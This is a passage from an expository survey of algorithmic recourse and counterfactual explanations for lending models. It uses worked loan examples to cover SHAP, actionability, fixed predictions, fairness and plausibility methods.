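Four questions give us a valid counterfactual at a distance of at most 0.547 and a proof that none exists within 0.469. The true minimum distance is 0.5, and more questions would narrow the gap between the bounds as far as we like. To get a second suggestion, we add a condition that excludes the first and search again. For a borrower with a $370 bill who had paid $40, the two suggestions were to pay $1,448, or to cut the bill to zero and pay $1,241.

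Karimi and colleagues' method found a counterfactual for every person in three datasets. In one of those datasets, a method based on integer programming found counterfactuals for only 18% of people when set to minimise the sum of the changes. Where both methods succeeded, Karimi and colleagues' counterfactuals were between 3% and 42% closer to the person's original data, depending on the dataset and the precision requested. But their neural networks had only two layers of ten neurons, and they acknowledged that the method needed to be faster for large models.

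Genetic search requires the least access to the model. It needs only the model's output, so it works on decision trees as well as on networks, but it doesn't guarantee that the result is the best one. In Lash and colleagues' version, the computer creates many randomly altered copies of a person's record and scores them. It then combines inputs from pairs of the better copies, adds further random changes, adjusts any copy that exceeds the budget to fit within it, and repeats. According to *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), the tool CFNOW takes another approach, finding any counterfactual first and then improving it.

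Proofs of closeness are rare because the closest counterfactual is often hard to find. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) reviewed what is known about this difficulty in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*. Finding the closest counterfactual is easy for a single linear model or decision tree. For common neural networks and for combinations of many models, it is NP-hard, which means that no fast method can solve every case unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They also proved that, unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee even a rough answer for networks with one hidden layer and yes-or-no inputs, where "rough" means a value of the 2017 objective within an exponentially large factor of the best one. For continuous inputs such as salary, the question is largely open.

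These results concern the hardest cases, but everyday searches often give useful answers. Artelt and colleagues suggest that researchers aim for a reasonably good counterfactual rather than insist on the closest one. A lender that follows this suggestion should tell an applicant only that $5,000 would have been enough, not that it was the least she needed.

### Important inputs and deciding inputs

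Many tools explain a model's output by giving each input an importance score. A popular one, SHAP, uses Shapley values from game theory. It starts from default values, typically those of an average applicant, and replaces them with the person's own values one at a time. An input's importance is the change in the model's score when SHAP replaces that input's value, averaged over all possible orders.

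Suppose the two-input lender's average applicant earns $90,000 and has saved $28,000, for a score of 230,000. Replacing the average salary with our applicant's lowers the score by 15,000 points, and replacing the average savings with hers lowers it by another 15,000, so the two inputs are equally important. She still doesn't know whether she has to improve one or both, or by how much.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues show that importance scores can mislead more seriously than this. In one of their examples, a system has three yes-or-no inputs, which we can call A, B and C, each worth 1 for yes and 0 for no. It approves when the score reaches 1:

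score = A + B + 10 × A × C + 10 × B × C

A person with three yeses scores 22. Starting from three noes, C adds nothing if it comes first, 10 if it comes second and 20 if it comes last, so its Shapley value is 10. A and B get 6 each. By this measure C is the most important input, but it never affects the decision. If A or B is a yes, the score is at least 1 without C, and if both are noes, C adds nothing. Reversing the approval requires changing both A and B.

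Computing importance for the decision instead of the score gives C 0, as it should, and A and B 0.5 each, but these numbers don't show which changes would reverse the decision. A system that approves only when A and B are both yeses produces the same numbers, and changing either input is enough to reverse its decision. A third system also produces them, although changing C alone reverses its decision. C still gets 0 there because its helpful and harmful effects in different orders cancel out in the average.

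Fernández-Loría and colleagues built these formulas to illustrate the point, and they stress that SHAP was not designed to explain decisions. They found similar patterns in real loan data when they trained a model on LendingClub loans and simulated a lender that refuses anyone whose predicted chance of default exceeds 23%. For four refused applicants, the amount requested was the most important input. They listed every counterfactual explanation for two of these applicants, six for the first and fifteen for the second. Only one explanation, that the amount was too large, appeared on both lists. The second applicant could have got the loan by either asking for less or earning more. When the simulated lender lowered its limit by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed both changes, but the importance scores for the two inputs stayed at 0.5 each.

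Like Martens and Provost, they look for a minimal set of inputs, and they replace each input in the set with a default value, whereas Wachter and colleagues search for the smallest sufficient change. For our applicant, with average values as defaults, raising only the salary to $90,000 gives 215,000 points, and so does raising only the savings to $28,000. Raising both gives 230,000. The sole explanation is therefore that her salary and savings are both below average, although $5,000 more in savings would have got her the loan.

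The choice of default can turn a point against an applicant into a point in favour. One refused LendingClub applicant had one more open credit line than the average borrower, and this counted against the application in two of the fifteen explanations. Fernández-Loría and colleagues then replaced the average with the number they would expect for an approved applicant whose other inputs were the same, and by that comparison the applicant had one credit line too few.

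## From 2018: restricting the advice to changes a person can make

Suppose the two-input lender also starts counting age. It adds 2,500 points for every year an applicant is under 40 and deducts 2,500 for every year over. Our applicant is 40, so she still scores 200,000, and being ten years younger would give her the 25,000 points she lacks. Suppose also that the median absolute deviations are $20,000 for salary, $2,000 for savings and ten years for age. The distance is then 1.25 for $25,000 more salary, 2.5 for $5,000 more savings and 1 for being ten years younger. The 2017 method picks the smallest distance, so the lender tells her that she would have got the loan if she had been 30.

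This is true of the model, and it could help her contest the decision, but she can't act on it. She also doesn't learn whether she could act on anything else. Ustun and colleagues, who first presented their work at a workshop in 2018, criticised the 2017 method because it doesn't restrict itself to changes a person can make, and because a possible change may still exist when it returns an impossible one. They wanted a method that either finds a change the person can make or proves that there isn't one.

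### The cheapest action that works

They wrote recourse as an optimisation problem:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

In this notation, x stands for the person's inputs, f for the model, and a for an action, which is a list of changes to the inputs. The action set A(x) contains every action open to someone with those inputs. An input is immutable if the action set allows no change to it, as with age. Other inputs, such as level of education, can change in only one direction, and some, such as the number of credit cards, can change only in whole steps.

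Suppose our applicant could get a raise of $5,000 or $10,000, and could save up to $4,000 more in steps of $1,000. The larger raise would give her 10,000 points, and saving the full $4,000 would give her 20,000. Neither is enough alone, but three combinations of a raise and extra savings are.

To compare actions, Ustun and colleagues define the cost of each as the largest shift in population percentile it requires in any one input. For example, a salary of $75,000 might be at the 50th percentile, $80,000 at the 55th and $85,000 at the 60th, while savings of $25,000, $28,000 and $29,000 might be at the 60th, 66th and 68th.

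| Raise | Extra savings | Score | Salary shift | Savings shift | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $4,000 | 225,000 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| $10,000 | $3,000 | 225,000 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| $10,000 | $4,000 | 230,000 | 10 | 8 | 10 |

The first action is the cheapest. With more inputs the combinations soon become too many to list by hand, so Ustun and colleagues use an integer program. Each allowed change a_jk to input j gets a switch v_jk, which is 1 if the person makes that change and 0 if not. One further switch, u_j, is 1 if the input stays as it is. The solver looks for the cheapest setting of the switches that satisfies three conditions:

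- u_j + v_j1 + v_j2 + … = 1, so that each input takes exactly one option;
- a_j = a_j1 × v_j1 + a_j2 × v_j2 + …, so that the change in the input is the chosen option;
- the sum of w_j × a_j is at least the shortfall, where w_j is the model's weight on input j. For our applicant, this means raise + 5 × extra savings ≥ 25,000.

The solver can't change immutable inputs because they have no switches. If no setting of the switches satisfies the conditions, the solver proves that none exists, which means the person has no recourse under the model. In the experiments, the solver took less than a tenth of a second per person.

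Like the MAD, percentiles can be a poor guide to effort, since by default the method treats a move of ten percentiles as equally hard for every input. Ustun and colleagues let an expert adjust this. They also offer a second measure of effort, which counts the same percentile gain as harder near the top. It divides the share of people above a person before the move by the share above her afterwards, then takes the natural logarithm. Moving from the 90th percentile to the 95th therefore scores 0.69, while moving from the 50th to the 55th scores only 0.11.

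After finding the easiest action, the solver can exclude that combination of inputs and search again. Ustun and colleagues call the resulting list of alternatives a flipset. One person refused by a credit-card model got a flipset with five items. The first was to raise the latest payment from nothing to $790. Another was to raise it to $515 and have a zero balance in two of the past six months instead of one. A third was to keep the payment the same and have a zero balance in four of the six months. Because an item can fail if the person also changes an input it doesn't mention, Ustun and colleagues suggest listing the inputs that must not change, or asking for slightly more than the minimum change.

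### When everyone has recourse

A linear model gives everyone recourse if it doesn't give every applicant the same answer and people can change all of its inputs, whatever their current values. It also does if the inputs have no limits and people can change at least one that affects the decision. The original two-input lender meets the second condition if we put no upper limit on savings, since someone with no salary and no savings would qualify with $45,000 in the bank, though that is a lot for such a person to save. Ustun and colleagues prefer loose limits, so that nobody can blame a finding of "no recourse" on a strict one, and use the cost function to identify absurd demands.

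Once the inputs have limits and an applicant can't change one of them, the guarantee no longer holds, even for the most accurate model. Suppose a lender has three yes-or-no inputs, and applicants with three yeses repay 62% of the time while those with two repay 38% of the time. The most accurate rule approves only people with three yeses, so it will always refuse anyone with a "no" on an input they can't change.

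Ustun and colleagues then looked at how ordinary modelling choices affect recourse. They trained nine models on the records of 30,000 credit-card customers, varying a penalty that makes a model use fewer inputs. The penalty hardly changed the error rate. With a small penalty everyone had recourse, but with larger ones some people lost it, and the median change required of those who kept it rose from 20 percentiles to 39. They traced the loss to one input, whether the person had ever defaulted on a loan, and replacing it with whether the person had defaulted recently would restore recourse.

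In a second experiment, they trained one model on 112,500 borrowers and another on the same borrowers without the under-35s, as might happen if a lender had few young customers. Each model approved 10% of people. For young adults, the median change needed for approval was 14 percentiles under the first model and 66 under the second.

The flipsets in this experiment also show how much the advice depends on the action set. One change listed for a 28-year-old was to increase the number of payments made 60 to 89 days late from zero to one. The researchers had made only age and number of dependants immutable, and had not ruled out changes that worsened a person's payment record.

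### Proving that nothing would help

The integer program works for linear models. For other models, one could use a linear approximation near the applicant, which might find an action but couldn't prove that none exists. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, avoided this problem by checking only whether any allowed action would change the prediction, rather than looking for the easiest one. If none would, the person has a fixed prediction.

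Their method first lists the person's reachable set, which is every combination of inputs she can get to. For our applicant, three salary options and five savings options make 15 combinations. The method then runs the model on each one. If the model approves any of them, she has recourse. If it refuses them all and the list is complete, her prediction is fixed, but if the list is incomplete, the method can't determine whether she has recourse. The method doesn't require knowing how the model works, and the same list can be used for any number of models. Because the lists grow very fast as inputs are added, the method splits the inputs into groups that don't constrain one another, lists each group's options separately and combines them.

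Sometimes we can show, without running the model, that our applicant has recourse. If she could reach the inputs of 10% of the people in a dataset who repaid their loans, a model that refuses fewer than 10% of those repayers must approve at least one person whose inputs she could reach.

Kothari and colleagues illustrate fixed predictions with 150 invented borrowers and two yes-or-no inputs, both of which can only go from no to yes.

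| Has applied before | Aged 60 or over | Defaulted | Repaid | Most accurate decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10 | 25 | approve |
| no | yes | 11 | 25 | approve |
| yes | no | 12 | 25 | approve |
| yes | yes | 27 | 15 | refuse |

The 42 people in the last row can't become younger or undo an earlier application, so their refusal is fixed, although 15 of them would have repaid. The model gets 48 of the 150 borrowers wrong. The only way to give the 42 recourse is to approve them as they are, which raises the number of errors to 60. Here recourse has a price in accuracy, but the price can be lower than it looks. Lenders see repayment records only for people they approve, so someone with a fixed refusal never gets to show that the model was wrong. (Fixed predictions are sometimes what one wants. A content filter that spammers can get past by changing a few words is a bad filter.)

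For the real tests, Kothari and colleagues used three public lending datasets and imposed only constraints that nobody could dispute. Some of these link inputs. For example, when an account gets two years older, so does its holder. They compared logistic regression, which is linear, with XGBoost and random forests, which combine many decision trees. The table gives the share of refused applicants with fixed predictions.

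| Dataset | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit (5,842 people) | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit (1,000) | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit (120,268) | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

The figures are minimums for these models, because every personal constraint shrinks the reachable set. They also vary a lot between models that predict about equally well. On the home-equity data, XGBoost and the random forest were equally accurate, so a lender could spare 9% of refused applicants a fixed refusal by choosing XGBoost.

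Kothari and colleagues also checked two existing tools for loopholes, where a tool gives advice that breaks the constraints, and blindspots, where it fails to find an action that exists. Ustun and colleagues' tool handled limits on single inputs but not links between them, and on the home-equity data it gave impossible advice to 41.1% of the people the linear model refused. With only simple constraints in force, about 99% of refused applicants seemed to have recourse. DiCE, the tool that searches for varied counterfactuals, gave impossible advice to 42.1% of those XGBoost refused and found nothing for another 42.7%, about half of whom did have recourse. Loopholes seem to me the worse failure, because an applicant may spend a year trying to follow impossible advice, whereas a blindspot at least produces an error message.

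The method can prove that a prediction is fixed only when the inputs take separate values, so the researchers had to sort quantities such as income into bands. It also checks one person at a time, so a lender that tests its model on last year's applicants may miss fixed predictions among next year's. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) extends the check to regions of inputs. A region is confined if everyone in it has a fixed prediction. If no applicant of the original two-input lender can add more than $10,000 of salary and $4,000 of savings, nobody can gain more than 30,000 points, and the lender can know before anyone applies that everyone who scores below 195,000 is in a confined region.

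### Reasons that lead nowhere

Refused applicants often get a short list of reasons instead of a flipset. Many lenders choose the reasons with SHAP or with LIME, which approximates the lender's model near the applicant with a simpler one and uses the simpler model's weights. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) measured how often changing a listed input would lead to approval.

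The responsiveness score of an input is the share of allowed changes to it that lead to approval when nothing else changes except what follows automatically. In one example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor is refused. The model would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor would always lead to approval, so that input scores 1, and age scores 0. If every input scores 0, either nothing the person can do will change the prediction, or they have to change at least two inputs at once.

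The score depends on the range of changes we allow. If our applicant could add up to $10,000 to her savings in steps of $1,000, six of the ten possible amounts would be enough and savings would score 0.6. If she could add up to $20,000, the score would be 0.8, though she would still need $5,000. Whether the score is above zero is more informative than its exact value.

Cheon and colleagues generated a four-reason explanation for everyone their models refused. The table shows, for logistic regression, how many explanations contained no input that could reverse the refusal on its own. The second column gives the share of people for whom no such input existed, which is the lowest failure rate any method could achieve.

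| Dataset | No single input works | LIME | SHAP | SHAP, changeable inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 59.0% | 92.7% | 77.3% | 70.3% |
| German credit | 25.8% | 91.7% | 100.0% | 65.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 27.6% | 65.5% | 46.8% | 33.1% |

Most of SHAP's failures were therefore unavoidable on the home-equity data but avoidable on the German data. Dropping the inputs that nobody can change helps, but less than one might hope. Explanations built from responsiveness scores never list a useless input, because the method excludes such inputs by definition, but 59% of refused home-equity applicants get no list at all. Cheon and colleagues would warn those who need to make several changes together, and would report fixed predictions to the model's developers or a regulator.

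Even when changing an input can get a loan approved, naming that input can mislead applicants who aren't told how far to change it or in which direction. In a further test with XGBoost, one person was using 99% of their available credit. The model would approve them at 66%, reject them at 55%, and approve them at anything below 50.4%. For another person, with a monthly income of $4,100, a change in income would lead to approval only if it was a drop of at least $581. Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME explanations named even one input that could lead to approval, would do so at any value past some threshold, and had to change in the direction people would expect.

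Cheon and colleagues' XGBoost model gave a fixed prediction to 53.1% of refused applicants in the home-equity data, while Kothari and colleagues' XGBoost model gave one to 22.3%. The two teams reported identical figures for the other two kinds of model, so the difference probably lies in how each trained XGBoost. A share of fixed predictions describes one trained model and shouldn't be quoted as a fact about a dataset or a type of model.

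### Limits set by the applicant

In the methods described so far, whoever writes the action set decides what applicants can do. But applicants differ. One can ask for a smaller loan, while another needs the full amount to pay for a roof. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking applicants about their limits before computing any advice. An applicant states her hard limits, which are the inputs she can't change at all, and her soft limits, which rank or rate how difficult the other inputs would be to change. The soft limits go into the cost function.

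They tested this on artificial loan data with four changeable inputs: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. One method searched a grid of all the options and accepted only plausible results. The other used a neural network trained to propose actions quickly, and it favored plausible results without requiring them.

| Inputs each person can change | Grid search: valid | Network: valid | Network: plausible |
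|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

When only two inputs can change, the network still finds an answer for nearly everyone, but half of its answers describe unlikely applicants. Soft limits did less damage. Rankings cut the share of people advised to change the input they least wanted to change from 85% to between 3% and 4%, with almost no loss of validity. Budde and colleagues drew the limits at random and did not ask real applicants, so the table shows how quickly the options run out but does not measure how constrained borrowers are.

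The researchers assume that people will state their limits honestly, since a false limit only gets them worse advice. That seems right as long as people get only advice. It would no longer be right if governments helped people whose limits left them without recourse, as the researchers also suggest, because people could then gain by stating false limits.

### Unequal costs

If people differ in what they can change, groups may differ too. Ustun and colleagues trained a model on data from 1,000 German borrowers, excluding gender. Men and women with the same repayment outcome and similar predicted risk still differed in how hard it would be to make the changes needed to reverse a refusal.

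von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, showed that this can happen when the decisions themselves look fair. Put into dollars, their example has two groups with the same average income, which is also the threshold for a credit card. Incomes follow a bell curve in both, with a standard deviation of $10,000 in one group and $20,000 in the other. The model approves half of each group and makes no mistakes. But refused applicants fall short by about $8,000 on average in the first group and $16,000 in the second.

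Von Kügelgen and colleagues consider this a failure of equal opportunity, though one objection is that the refused members of the second group may just be poorer. They also propose a stricter test for individuals, under which recourse should be as difficult for a person as it would have been if she had belonged to the other group. This test meets the objection better than comparing averages does, but it requires a causal model of how group membership affects everything else.

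They applied the individual test to US census records and found a large gap. For one woman aged 38 or over who wasn't a US national and worked 25 hours a week, the lowest-cost way to get a favourable prediction was to work 92 hours, at a cost of 67. Had she been a man with US nationality, it would have been to get a professional degree, at a cost of 5.5. The two pieces of advice are strikingly different, but I wouldn't put much weight on the numbers. The size of the gap mostly depends on the units, because the 67 is the number of extra hours, while the degree has a low cost because the dataset records education in a few numbered levels.

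A lender could train its model to equalise the average distance to the boundary, as Gupta and colleagues proposed in 2019. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey by Popoola and Sheppard (2026), reports that this reduces accuracy only slightly. In simulations by von Kügelgen and colleagues, however, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 68.1% on one dataset, though only from 90.8% to 90.1% on another. In the credit-card example, no adjustment to the model can work short of approving everyone or no one. Von Kügelgen and colleagues instead suggest subsidies for the poorest members of the second group. The public rather than the lender would pay for these subsidies, which would bring recipients closer to the threshold without changing who gets a card.

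Audits can also miss differences in the effort required of each group if they don't consider which inputs each person can change. In one simulation, Budde and colleagues assigned race at random, so that it had no effect on anyone's finances, but made it strongly affect which inputs a person could change. Getting a better decision then took more effort for some racial groups than for others, and an audit that assumed everyone could make the same changes would have missed this.

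### Who chose the goal

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that all this work takes the person's goal for granted. Recourse, he writes, "usually begins once the target has already been fixed", whether that is credit, a job or a university place. He is concerned with large decisions, such as choosing a career, in which people are still working out what they want. Showing someone an efficient route to an outcome that an institution has defined may make it harder for them to ask whether they want it.

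A loan applicant can fairly reply that she had already answered that question when she applied. Credit is also useful for many purposes, so she can change her goals and still benefit from it. Ji himself calls recourse a major advance. He cites philosophical work by Venkatasubramanian and Alfano that values it as a lasting ability to get bad decisions reversed, which would be useful to a person even if her goals changed.

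The reply works for the loan itself but not always for the changes needed to get it. The lender chose the inputs, and advice to take a professional degree or work 92 hours a week affects much more than borrowing. An applicant who could set her own limits could rule out changes she doesn't want as well as ones she can't make. But on Budde and colleagues' figures, someone who ruled out two of the four would have only about an even chance of getting plausible advice that works.

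## From 2019: asking whether the changed applicant could exist

A profile can satisfy every rule about what a person may change and still match no real person. Poyiadzi and colleagues imagine an insurer that refuses life insurance to a severely disabled applicant and advises them to do more sport. Most people can exercise more, so a typical action set would permit the change. But the insurer may never have had a customer with that disability who did that much sport.

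The applicant may be unable to follow such advice. Even if they can, the model may be wrong about the new profile, because classifiers tend to be less reliable where they have seen few examples, especially close to the decision boundary. Poyiadzi and colleagues warn that a borrower who makes the suggested changes could get the loan and then default. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) write in *CEL*, a benchmark of 14 methods on 18 datasets, that asking only for valid and close counterfactuals often produces unrealistic ones.

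### Why the closest counterfactual is often an odd one

Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier, such as a 3-D-printed turtle that an image classifier took for a rifle. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) describes an applicant who gets her loan by claiming two more pets than she has, which the bank probably won't check. Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", and their search method closely resembles those used to find adversarial examples.

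Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, proved that the two searches can give identical results on a linear model. With squared distance and a suitable λ, the 2017 method matches DeepFool, a popular method of attack. If the model's weights are w and the applicant is m points short, both change her inputs by

m × w ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

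The two-input lender has weights of 1 and 5, whose squares add up to 26, and our applicant is 25,000 points short. If we measure distance in plain dollars, both methods add 25,000 × 1 ÷ 26 = $962 to her salary and 25,000 × 5 ÷ 26 = $4,808 to her savings. The formula uses only her shortfall and the model's weights, not data about other applicants, so it can produce a profile that no real applicant has.

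The more inputs a model has, the less likely it is that the changed applicant could exist. Freiesleben explains that the possible combinations of inputs then vastly outnumber the examples the model learned from, and that examples of different classes lie far apart. The closest point that the model puts in another class is therefore probably somewhere between the known examples, where the model has to extrapolate. A minimal change can also break the links between inputs, such as savings tending to rise with salary. Freiesleben thinks this affects image classifiers more than models with a few meaningful inputs, which often extrapolate better. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) also warns that crossing a nearby boundary may lead to a region with few examples of the wanted class.

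Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, tested how common the problem is in tabular data. They call a counterfactual justified if a path connects it to a correctly classified training example without crossing the decision boundary. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated pocket, where the model gives the wanted answer although no known example supports it. Between 29% and 81% of the cases tested had such a pocket nearby, depending on the data and the model.

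A search won't necessarily end up in a nearby pocket. When Laugel and colleagues ran three search methods on the riskier cases in the reoffending data, the source of the 81% figure, at least 94% of the results were justified. On a small dataset about flowers, the share fell to 63% for two of the methods. A linear model has no pockets, because everything it approves forms a single region. The two-input lender will still approve a salary of $1,000 with savings of $44,800, which is odd, but not because of a pocket.

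Freiesleben argues that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples differ, mainly because an adversarial example has to fool the classifier. A perfect classifier of handwritten digits would have no adversarial examples, but we could still ask for the smallest change that turns a 3 into a 9. He adds that a counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original, while an adversarial example can be slightly further away and still work. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, regard the two as formally equivalent. They distinguish them by whether the changed inputs mean anything to people, as a salary does but a single pixel does not.

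By Freiesleben's test, a counterfactual for our applicant is adversarial if the model approves the changed profile but a borrower with that profile would not repay. If no borrower has ever had that profile, the lender has no repayment records to check, which is a good reason to prefer profiles that real borrowers have had. That preference doesn't remove the risk. Some attacks also search only among realistic inputs. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared one of these with a counterfactual method of the same type on census and criminal-justice data. The two methods largely agreed on which inputs to change most, with average rank correlations between 0.90 and 1.

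### Paths through real applicants

FACE, the method that Poyiadzi and colleagues proposed for finding paths through real people's data, works as follows:

1. Treat each person in the dataset as a point, and link any two people who are no further apart than a set limit.
2. Remove links that would require an impossible change, such as getting younger.
3. Give each link a cost, which is its length multiplied by a number that grows as the data get sparser. In their experiments this number was −log(density), with the density measured halfway along the link when they estimated it directly.
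4. Select as possible destinations the people whom the model approves with enough confidence and who have enough others around them.
5. Find the cheapest path from the applicant to any of these destinations.

Suppose the two-input lender has five earlier applicants on file who are fairly similar to ours. We measure distances in median absolute deviations, which are $20,000 for salary and $10,000 for savings.

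| Person | Salary | Savings | Score | Decision | Distance from our applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $75,000 | $30,500 | 227,500 | approval | 0.55 |
| B | $82,000 | $25,000 | 207,000 | refusal | 0.35 |
| C | $90,000 | $26,000 | 220,000 | refusal | 0.85 |
| D | $98,000 | $27,000 | 233,000 | approval | 1.35 |
| E | $67,000 | $33,000 | 232,000 | approval | 1.20 |

A is the approved person closest to our applicant. If the limit for a link is 0.6, our applicant is linked to A and B, B is linked to C, and C is linked to D. E has no links, because even the nearest person, A, is 0.65 away. FACE can't suggest E's profile, however many people resemble E, because no chain of links connects our applicant to E.

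Now suppose that few people have profiles like A's, so the density is 0.01 on the way to A, but 0.2 all the way from our applicant to D. The link to A has a weight of 0.55 × 4.61 = 2.53. The path to D through B and C has a total length of 1.35 and a total weight of 1.35 × 1.61 = 2.17. FACE therefore recommends D's profile, although it is more than twice as far away as A's. A strict enough requirement for the density around a destination would have ruled out A from the start.

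Poyiadzi and colleagues tested FACE on artificial data and on images of handwritten digits, where one path led from a 0 through other zeros to an 8. They left tests on real data that change over time to future work. According to *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022), a common implementation of FACE needs memory that grows with the square of the number of people, so 100,000 applicants would mean ten billion pairs. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) also looks for a path through dense regions, but estimates the density with a Bayesian network, a compact model of how the inputs depend on one another.

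### Searching only among realistic profiles

FACE can suggest only profiles that are already on file. A generative model can suggest new ones that resemble the records it was trained on. A common type is the variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses each record into a short list of numbers, and its decoder turns such a list back into a full record. A search can change the numbers in this list rather than changing the applicant's inputs directly, then decode the list and run the lender's model on the result.

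Suppose everyone on file has saved exactly a third of their salary. One number, t, is then enough to describe a person, and the decoder turns it into a salary of 3t and savings of t. The lender's score is 3t + 5 × t = 8t, which reaches 225,000 when t is 28,125. The search would return a salary of $84,375 with savings of $28,125, which is also the profile our applicant would have had on the backtracking reading. This is 0.78 away from her real profile. The closest counterfactual, a salary of $75,000 with savings of $30,000, is 0.5 away, but the search can't find it because no value of t produces it.

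Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019) introduced one such method, REVISE, in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*. REVISE searches the compressed numbers by gradient descent, while another method, C-CHVAE, tries random points in a growing sphere around the applicant until one decodes to an approved profile (Panagiotou, Heurich and colleagues, *TABCF*, 2024). The random search is more efficient but may miss the best answer. A third method, CLUE, favours profiles about which the classifier is confident (*Decomposing Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decision Making*, 2022).

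The results of a search like this depend on the quality of its generative model, as *Counterfactual Training* (2026) notes of REVISE. That paper instead trains the classifier itself to have plausible counterfactuals. A lender could do this when building a new model, but it does not help someone who has to explain the decisions of an old one.

### Two methods from 2026

Sabu and colleagues start with people in the training data who had good outcomes, such as borrowers who repaid, and learn how probable each profile is among them. For a particular applicant, they multiply the probability of every profile by

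e^(−δ × distance − ν × number of changed inputs)

and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The settings δ (delta) and ν (nu) control how strongly the method favours small changes and few changes. They call the result a tractable recourse distribution (TRD).

Suppose 20% of borrowers who repaid had D's profile and 1% had A's, so that D's is 20 times as probable. Sabu and colleagues used δ = 2 and ν = 1 for one lending dataset. With those values, D's profile ends up only about 1.5 times as probable as A's, because D's is further from our applicant's and differs from it in two inputs instead of one.

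The distribution is a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that allows exact reweighting without retraining. Sabu and colleagues fix the inputs the applicant can't change, exclude changes in forbidden directions, and draw 10,000 profiles at random. They discard those the lender's model rejects or that break known causal rules, group the rest by similarity, and give the applicant the most central profile in each group. In tests on three datasets, everyone got at least one feasible suggestion, and the average was between about three and four.

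Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026), in *FCx*, train a variational autoencoder to produce counterfactuals directly. Inputs such as race bypass the network, so it can't alter them. During training, the network incurs penalties for:

- failing to reverse the decision
- moving far from the original profile
- changing many inputs
- breaking written rules, for example that nobody gets younger and that gaining a degree takes time
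- ignoring relationships between inputs that an algorithm has inferred from the data
- producing outliers

A further penalty keeps the compressed numbers close to a standard bell curve.

On four datasets, three about income and one about law students, every FCx suggestion reversed the decision. The share of suggestions that obeyed the written rules ranged from 75% to 95%, short of the guaranteed feasibility claimed in the abstract, because a penalty discourages violations but doesn't prevent them. This share was still higher than that of any other method tested in seven of eight comparisons. Without the inferred relationships, it fell from 84% to 71% on one dataset.

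The evidence that FCx's suggestions are plausible is weaker. Markou and colleagues use the local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around a given point with the density around its neighbours. But they define the neighbours as other counterfactuals, not real people, so a method that gave everyone much the same unrealistic advice could score well.

### The price in distance

A plausible profile is usually further from the applicant than the closest one. Sabu and colleagues ran an existing optimiser, LiCE, with and without its plausibility term, which allows a fairly clean comparison. The table gives averages over all the profiles each method suggested. The implausibility score is the negative logarithm of a profile's probability among people with good outcomes, so a profile that scores one point lower is about 2.7 times as likely.

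| Dataset | Measure | LiCE without plausibility | LiCE | TRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | distance | 6.49 | 10.36 | 14.50 |
| | implausibility | 19.41 | 12.11 | 14.24 |
| German credit | distance | 2.70 | 2.68 | 9.19 |
| | implausibility | 32.97 | 22.35 | 19.49 |
| Give Me Some Credit | distance | 3.57 | 6.06 | 12.16 |
| | implausibility | 18.79 | 10.86 | 9.74 |

Adding plausibility to LiCE increased the distance by 60% on the census data and by 70% on Give Me Some Credit, but not at all on German credit. On the census data it also cut the share of people who got a feasible suggestion, from 97% to 89%.

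TRD's distances are longer still, but seeking plausibility explains only part of that. TRD doesn't look for the closest profile, and it offers people several different routes, whereas LiCE's ten suggestions were nearly always versions of the same route. TRD's plausibility scores are also somewhat inflated, because they come from the same learned distribution that TRD draws its suggestions from. Even so, LiCE has the better average plausibility score on the census data, although Sabu and colleagues write that TRD has the best on all three datasets.

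A lender using TRD can choose how much distance to accept by setting δ. On Give Me Some Credit, raising δ from 0 to 8 cut the average distance from 20.40 to 9.41, but the implausibility of the best suggestion rose from 5.46 to 12.67. On the census data, raising δ from 0.6 to 4 cut the distance from 13.40 to 9.73, but the share of people who got any feasible suggestion fell from 100% to 58%.

### Common, reachable and fair

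Other people's profiles may not show what our applicant can do. B, C and D are three different people, and the file doesn't show that anyone moved from one profile to the next. She might find it much easier to save another $5,500 and match A than to earn another $23,000 and match D. FACE steers her away from A's profile because it is rare, but a profile can be rare without being hard to reach.

FACE suggests only records of real people, and in Markou and colleagues' comparison, none of its suggestions on a large census dataset counted as an outlier. Yet only 4% of them satisfied the rule that people can't get younger. Markou and colleagues don't say whether they gave FACE this rule, though Poyiadzi and colleagues call such rules essential for useful advice.

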